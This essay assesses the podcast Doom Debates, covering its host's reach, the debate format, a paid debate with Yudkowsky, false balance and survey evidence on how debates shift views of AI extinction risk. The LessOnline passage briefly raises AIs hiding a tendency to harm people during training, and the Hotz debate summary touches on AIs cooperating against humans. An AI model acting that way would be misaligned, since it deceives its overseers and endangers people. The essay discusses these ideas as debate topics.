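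Elmore made a harsher version of the complaint in Doom Debates' *These Effective Altruists Betrayed Me* (2025), recorded at an unofficial launch party for the book. She argued that AI safety insiders care more about their reputation in the technology world than about reducing the risk, and she and Shapira called the community a "circular firing squad". Shapira later said that the people who run LessWrong had told him the site exists to bring out new information, and that another book by Yudkowsky saying what he has always said offers little that is new. He accepted that it was their site, but he was sad that MIRI had no other community to rally round it.

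The exchange on LessWrong doesn't support Elmore's claim about motives. The objector later wrote that he agreed with nearly everything she and Shapira had said on the show, except about where to campaign. The book also did well without the campaign, though more support from LessWrong might have helped. It became a *New York Times* bestseller, and by mid-2026 Elmore was hearing every day from people who had come to PauseAI after reading it.

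### Can prominent people still ignore an invitation?

Shapira will consider the show a success when the people he invites can't ignore it. He and his producer post pictures on Twitter that look like trading cards, each with a person's photograph and the word "Invited", hoping that a hundred likes will embarrass the person into replying. In February 2026 he said that this worked about one time in ten and that the rate was rising. He had yet to get Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Pinker or the investor David Sacks.

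The acceptance rate is a poor measure of this goal, because Shapira could raise it by inviting less famous people. It matters more whether refusing has consequences. In 2024 the AI commentator David Shapiro agreed to a debate and then changed his mind, so Shapira made an episode responding to Shapiro's videos instead. Shapira has almost no other way to penalize a refusal, and criticism on a show with a few thousand viewers is a very light penalty for someone like Altman. A better sign of success would be other interviewers asking Altman why he won't go on the show.

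The guests have included some people close to the AI companies, such as Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023. Ball took a job at OpenAI some months after his debate with Tegmark, which grew out of a dispute they were already having about the petition. Shapira wants the show to get people to argue about such disputes at length and on the record. But he also hopes that people at Anthropic watch, and the episode with Elmore can't have made it easier to book Amodei. She called Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had recently joined the company, a sellout. Shapira objected when she speculated about people's motives, saying that public critics should give their targets the benefit of the doubt.

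Shapira guessed in February that the show was about 1% of the way to where it needs to be. He added that this could mean it was halfway there, since audiences tend to grow exponentially. That would be right if the show started at 0.01%, so that it has grown a hundredfold and needs to do so once more, and if its influence grows at the same rate as its audience.

### Standing in the field, and concern outside it

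Shapira has more standing inside AI safety than this test suggests. The best evidence is that he helps recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives him a say in where other people's money goes. The Frame Fellowship, a San Francisco programme for people who make videos about AI safety, also invited him to give a talk, in which he told the show's history. One fellow had already interviewed him for a French channel, and another referred to "another mentor", as if Shapira were one too. A third had discovered Doom Debates only the previous weekend.

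The show has also sponsored two conferences, LessOnline and Manifest. Anyone with the money can sponsor a conference, so this is evidence of the show's ambition more than of esteem for it. But the team behind LessWrong runs LessOnline, so the quarrel over the book evidently didn't end relations. At the 2026 conference, Shapira (2026) recorded an episode in which he argued with attendees. One of them, Federico, was more optimistic than Shapira about Shapira's influence. He thought that people like Shapira would point out the danger and humanity would respond sanely, so dangerous AI would not arrive soon. Shapira replied that humanity is "generally insane".

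Public concern about AI has grown, but much of it has nothing to do with the show. Elmore recalled that a majority of American adults already supported a six-month pause when the Future of Life Institute proposed one in 2023, a year before the first episode. By then, ChatGPT had alarmed many people, including Shapira. Elmore credits the book with bringing people to PauseAI and with affecting Senator Bernie Sanders, who has made AI one of his main issues. Doom Debates promoted the book, but so did many others. The show's audience is too small to move national opinion directly. Its 20,000 viewing hours a month are equivalent to 10,000 people watching two hours each.

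Doom Debates could still have changed the minds of a few thousand people, or of a few influential ones. In 2024, Trazzi asked what Shapira expected viewers to do once they were convinced. He suggested asking them how their views had shifted and counting how many joined PauseAI's chat server. Shapira promised to do both. Neither the fundraising page nor the appeal that Shapira published in August 2026 gives any results, though both include comments from donors. One donor, Mariano, writes on the fundraising page that Shapira has inspired him to get more involved in AI safety advocacy.

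## Does debate help the public understand AI existential risk?

Nobody has published a survey of the show's viewers, so the case that Doom Debates helps the public rests mostly on an argument about debate itself. Four premises run through Shapira's talks and interviews:

1. Influential people make weak claims about AI risk on friendly podcasts, and nobody challenges them.
2. A challenge brings out the reasons behind a claim.
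3. Viewers who hear those reasons understand the question better.
4. The people whose views matter most will eventually take part.

Understanding the question is different from agreeing with Shapira. Viewers have learned something if they can now explain why Robin Hanson thinks superintelligence could be a century away, even if their P(doom) stays the same. But they may have learned nothing if their P(doom) jumps from 5% to 50% because Shapira was the quicker debater. Nearly all the available measurements are of opinions, so they are better evidence of persuasion than of understanding.

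### What a challenge brings out

The evidence that influential claims go unchallenged comes mostly from what Shapira happens to hear. He complains, for example, that Steven Pinker made weak points about AI on another podcast and the host didn't push back at all. He is surely right about some interviews, but a person who listens for bad arguments will remember the hosts who let them pass. Counting the critical follow-up questions in fifty popular interviews with AI executives would be a better test. The complaint also applies to doomers, since Doom Debates is mostly friendly when Shapira interviews an ally such as Yudkowsky.

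There is better evidence that challenging guests brings out their reasons. Shapira says that more than half of what he says in a debate is an attempt to restate the guest's position and work out what it implies. This is how he found that Liam Robins's estimates implied a far higher P(doom) than Robins had stated. A friendly interviewer would probably have missed the discrepancy.

Challenges can also show listeners which of Shapira's own assumptions need more support. At the LessOnline conference in June 2026, Shapira (2026) defended three claims against a line of attendees. One was that humanity would probably die out even if AI companies learned to make superintelligent AI do what its owner wants, because the rival owners would end up in an unstable arms race. An attendee called William replied that the leading labs were a month or more ahead of the rest, and that an aligned superintelligence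 with such a lead would use it to keep the peace. Another, Marius, pointed out that Shapira had assumed there would be several rival powers, and said that someone making a three-step case for doom should have to justify that. Shapira explained that he had meant five or more. Marius then asked whether one lab was more likely to pull away from the others, and Shapira said he hadn't thought about it and could go either way.

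Debate doesn't always make the disagreement clear. The day after he debated Yudkowsky in 2023, George Hotz was still guessing at what they had disagreed about. In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023), he suggested it was whether AIs will look like formal systems or "inscrutable weight matrices". He was happier with a narrower disagreement, about whether superintelligent AIs could cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Yudkowsky thought they could, and Hotz disagreed. This matters because AIs that can't trust one another would find it harder to unite against humans. In *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a viewer complained that the two spent a lot of time on the strategies of superhuman agents, though both accepted that humans can't predict those strategies.

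### Who won, and why it tells viewers little

An old objection to debate is that it rewards skill more than truth, and Shapira's experience supports it. He says a number of viewers thought Hotz had beaten Yudkowsky, but when Shapira debated Hotz a couple of weeks later, people told Shapira that he had beaten Hotz. Yudkowsky and Shapira defend nearly the same thesis, so the thesis can't explain why the verdicts differed.

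This evidence is weak in some ways. Shapira is remembering comments from people who liked him, and different people may have commented each time. He may also have had better arguments, since he could prepare by watching Hotz's first debate. But a viewer who treated each result as evidence about AI would have become less worried and then more worried within a month, with no news about AI in between.

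Shapira has also said that he doesn't see anyone debating AI doom better than he does. If he's right, his victories are weak evidence for his thesis. Suppose he would win 90% of his debates if his thesis were true and 80% if it were false (both numbers are invented). A viewer who began by giving the thesis a 20% chance should raise that to only 22% after seeing him win a debate. The arguments themselves might justify a much bigger change, but the viewer would have to judge them without regard to who won.

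Viewers tend to see their own side win. Shapira says a guest will often go home happy because fans tell him he "slayed" Shapira, while Shapira's fans say the opposite. He says he makes the show for a "hidden audience of independents" whose minds change slightly with each episode. Such viewers can be hard to keep. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate* discusses a debate held outside Doom Debates between Guillaume Verdon, who used his Twitter name, and the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy. The writer sat between the two camps and hoped to hear solid new arguments for slowing AI down, but after an hour called the debate "insufferable".

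### A host who is also a contestant

On most episodes Shapira both runs the debate and takes part in it. He chooses the guest, the questions and the title, and his team typically spends about twelve hours editing. He also decides what to publish, and says he has held back a debate only when the guest was unknown and it went in a way nobody would care to watch.

The LessOnline event gave some of this power to the audience. Each claim got fifteen minutes, and whenever half the audience raised their flags, Shapira's producer called up the next challenger. Ten turns took about 37 minutes. The audience could remove an unproductive challenger but not Shapira, although he acknowledged that some flags were probably aimed at his answers. The flags also cut off promising exchanges. An attendee called Ishan said he saw no good evidence that AIs would tend toward killing people and merely hide it during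 training. The flags went up just after Shapira began to explain why he thought this was the wrong kind of evidence to ask for.

In Shapira's defence, he is open about which side he is on, so viewers can allow for it. He also checks that he has understood his opponents, and he has offered to let another moderator run debates. A different format would help more. In *Anti-Debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy*, the organisers let the two men debate normally for a while, then asked each to make the best case for the other's view, attack his own, and look for a solution that combined both views. Shapira once argued Hanson's side as practice for debating him, and if he had done this in front of Hanson, Hanson could have corrected him.

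### The $10,000 debate

The people Shapira most wants on the show usually ignore his invitations, and some of the people most eager to debate are poor opponents, as Yudkowsky found in May 2026.

An anonymous Twitter user, whom Shapira called 47F, had been offering $5,000 for a debate about AI. He considered debating Shapira, then settled on Yudkowsky for $10,000. An escrow company held the money and was to release it if Yudkowsky turned up. Shapira (2026) said in *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?* that Yudkowsky didn't need the money but, as Shapira understood it, thought people should have some way to show that they really wanted to debate him. Shapira moderated the debate and put the recording on his personal YouTube channel, which he said "has nothing to do with the word doom". In the same livestream, he said that people had criticised some recent Doom Debates episodes, about the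 violence issue, as low quality.

The payment showed that 47F was keen, but not that he would argue in good faith. He described himself as the director of an AI lab, opened by announcing that he forfeited, and then interrupted, yelled and swore. *Please be serious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, conceded that Yudkowsky may have looked sane by comparison but argued that he shouldn't have been there. It said that respected people protect their reputations by being choosy about whom they appear with, and that Yudkowsky had done the opposite while wearing a steampunk costume. It begged him to stop making public appearances. The post had only two points and no comments, so it can't be taken as the forum's opinion. But its author does believe that AI poses an existential risk, and called the event a Doom Debates podcast even though it was on a different channel.

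The blogger defenderofthebasic, in *Yudkowsky is not a serious researcher*, complained that someone who debates like a politician will beat someone who debates like a scientist, at least in the eyes of people who don't know the subject. A commenter replied that 47F was the one behaving like a politician. According to this commenter, 47F never intended a real debate and hoped that paying Yudkowsky would give him legal grounds to restrict what Yudkowsky says about AI. In another exchange on the blog, someone concluded that two political figures had been fighting and asked which of them was right, the question a debate is supposed to help answer.

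Shapira and his producer reviewed the event on 8 May. Shapira's chapter titles for the review include "Liron's Jerry Springer Moment", a reference to a talk show known for its brawls, and "Five Minutes In, Already Unhinged", which was a viewer's comment. According to another chapter, Yudkowsky wanted a second round. If there is one, the LessOnline rule would help, because an audience with flags could have ended the first round within minutes.

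### Guests who change their minds

Shapira admits that guests rarely change their P(doom). His "greatest victory" by mid-2025 was raising one guest's estimate, almost certainly Robins's, by five percentage points. Destiny's estimate rose in a later episode.

Shapira has changed his own mind too. He used to think unemployment caused by AI was not a problem, but the computer scientist David Duvenaud came on the show and persuaded him to worry about "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose their economic leverage, and then their control, without any sudden takeover. It is a good sign for the format that the host learned from a guest.

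The most dramatic change on record is that of the economics writer Noah Smith. In the title of a second interview with him, published in March, Shapira (2026) announced that Smith's P(doom) "Just Shot Up 10x". Smith had returned to explain the change, so it happened before the second interview. The first may have contributed, but there is no mention of that in the show's description, and AI advanced quickly between the two interviews. A tenfold rise could also be small in absolute terms, such as from 0.5% to 5%. Somebody would have to ask Smith what changed his mind to find out whether the first interview mattered.

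Eneasz Brodski doesn't expect anyone to change their mind in a single conversation. It took him months of arguing online to stop believing in God. He and Shapira compared Doom Debates to the public debates about religion in the 2000s. Christopher Hitchens and other well-known atheists rarely converted an opponent, but Brodski and Shapira think they gradually won over the audience. If persuasion works that way, it hardly matters that guests leave Doom Debates unconvinced. But religion could have lost ground for many other reasons, and neither man gave any evidence that the debates were responsible. Shapira argued that atheism had won because nobody on tech Twitter argues from religious premises any more, but tech Twitter isn't representative of the country.

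### Is it false balance?

False balance means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion favors one. The psychologist Derek Koehler tested its effects in *Can journalistic "false balance" distort public perception of consensus in expert opinion?* (2016). Everyone in his experiments saw a full count of how a panel of experts had divided on various questions, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments thought the experts agreed less than they really did, even though they could see the count.

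AI risk is a harder case than vaccines or climate change because there is no comparable consensus for a debate to distort. A large 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Among the 1,321 who answered, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. Shapira's 50% and Dean Ball's 0.01% are therefore both unusual among researchers. An episode that gives the two equal time could easily leave viewers thinking that experts split into two camps, when many of them are somewhere in between.

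Counting experts has its own problems. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about it were the least concerned. This may be because learning the arguments makes experts worry, or because worried experts are more likely to learn them. Shapira could at least tell viewers where his and the guest's figures fall among researchers' answers, though Koehler's results suggest that this would help less than one might hope.

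### Measured changes of opinion

The best-known vote on a debate about AI risk took place in Toronto in June 2023, when the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, asked the audience whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Max Tegmark and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio argued that it does. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion, and 92% said they might change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a three-point swing against the motion and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

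That result is close to worthless. Karl von Wendt (2023) explained in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the voting system failed at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. The video of the debate showed 61% in favour, which the organisers later changed to 64%. Nobody knows how many people replied. Even if nobody changed their mind, measured support would have fallen from 67% to 64% if opponents of the motion were 14% more likely than supporters to answer the email.

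Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. But a three-point swing is a net change, so 20% could have moved one way and 17% the other.

Comments about the debate are more informative than the vote. One person who replied to von Wendt thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points but still moved toward Bengio's view, because the two had said only things this person already knew and agreed with. A reader of *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes* was frustrated that Bengio and Tegmark had never explained, step by step, how a catastrophe would happen. A two-hour episode of Doom Debates at least has time for such an explanation.

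An event at Harvard in March 2026 provided better data. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at Nate Soares's talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed surveys both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 didn't change them.

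The effect depended heavily on how much people already knew about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Regular viewers of Doom Debates probably belong in the lower half of this table. If so, the show changes few minds among its most loyal viewers and would change more by reaching new ones. The people who knew most probably changed their estimates less because they had heard the arguments before. Their initial estimates weren't noticeably higher, so they could have raised them about as much as anyone else. Only two experts lowered their estimates, which is too few to support much of a conclusion.

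The study has no control group, and Soares was both the speaker and an author. People answered the second survey straight after listening to him, so nobody knows whether the change lasted a week. Kestin asked questions and had no opposing thesis to defend, so the event was more like one of Shapira's friendlier interviews than a debate.

The survey asked people how confident they were in their estimates but didn't test their understanding. The share who felt very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%, and the people who had known only a little gained the most confidence. Kestin and Soares take the link between rising estimates and rising confidence as a sign of greater clarity. It could also be a warning sign, because an hour with a persuasive speaker can make a newcomer feel sure about a question that specialists still dispute. Asking people to state the best argument against Soares's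 view, before and after, would have helped show whether they understood the question better or only felt more confident.

Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch came closer to testing debate itself in *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (2019). In six experiments, they exposed people to someone who denied scientific findings, mostly about vaccination, and varied how a defender of the science responded. Leaving the denier unanswered did the most damage to people's attitudes and intentions. Correcting the facts and pointing out the denier's misleading technique each helped, but doing both worked no better than doing one. They found no sign that answering a denier backfires.

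These experiments support Shapira's reaction episodes more than his debates. Pinker had already reached another podcast's listeners when Shapira answered him, but a guest on Doom Debates brings the claims Shapira wants to rebut to a new audience. Viewers of Doom Debates also choose to watch, often because they already agree, while Schmid and Betsch decided what their participants saw. The comparison with vaccines depends on the assumption that one side has the facts. Someone who thinks Shapira is wrong about AI could cite the same experiments as a reason to go on his show and answer him.
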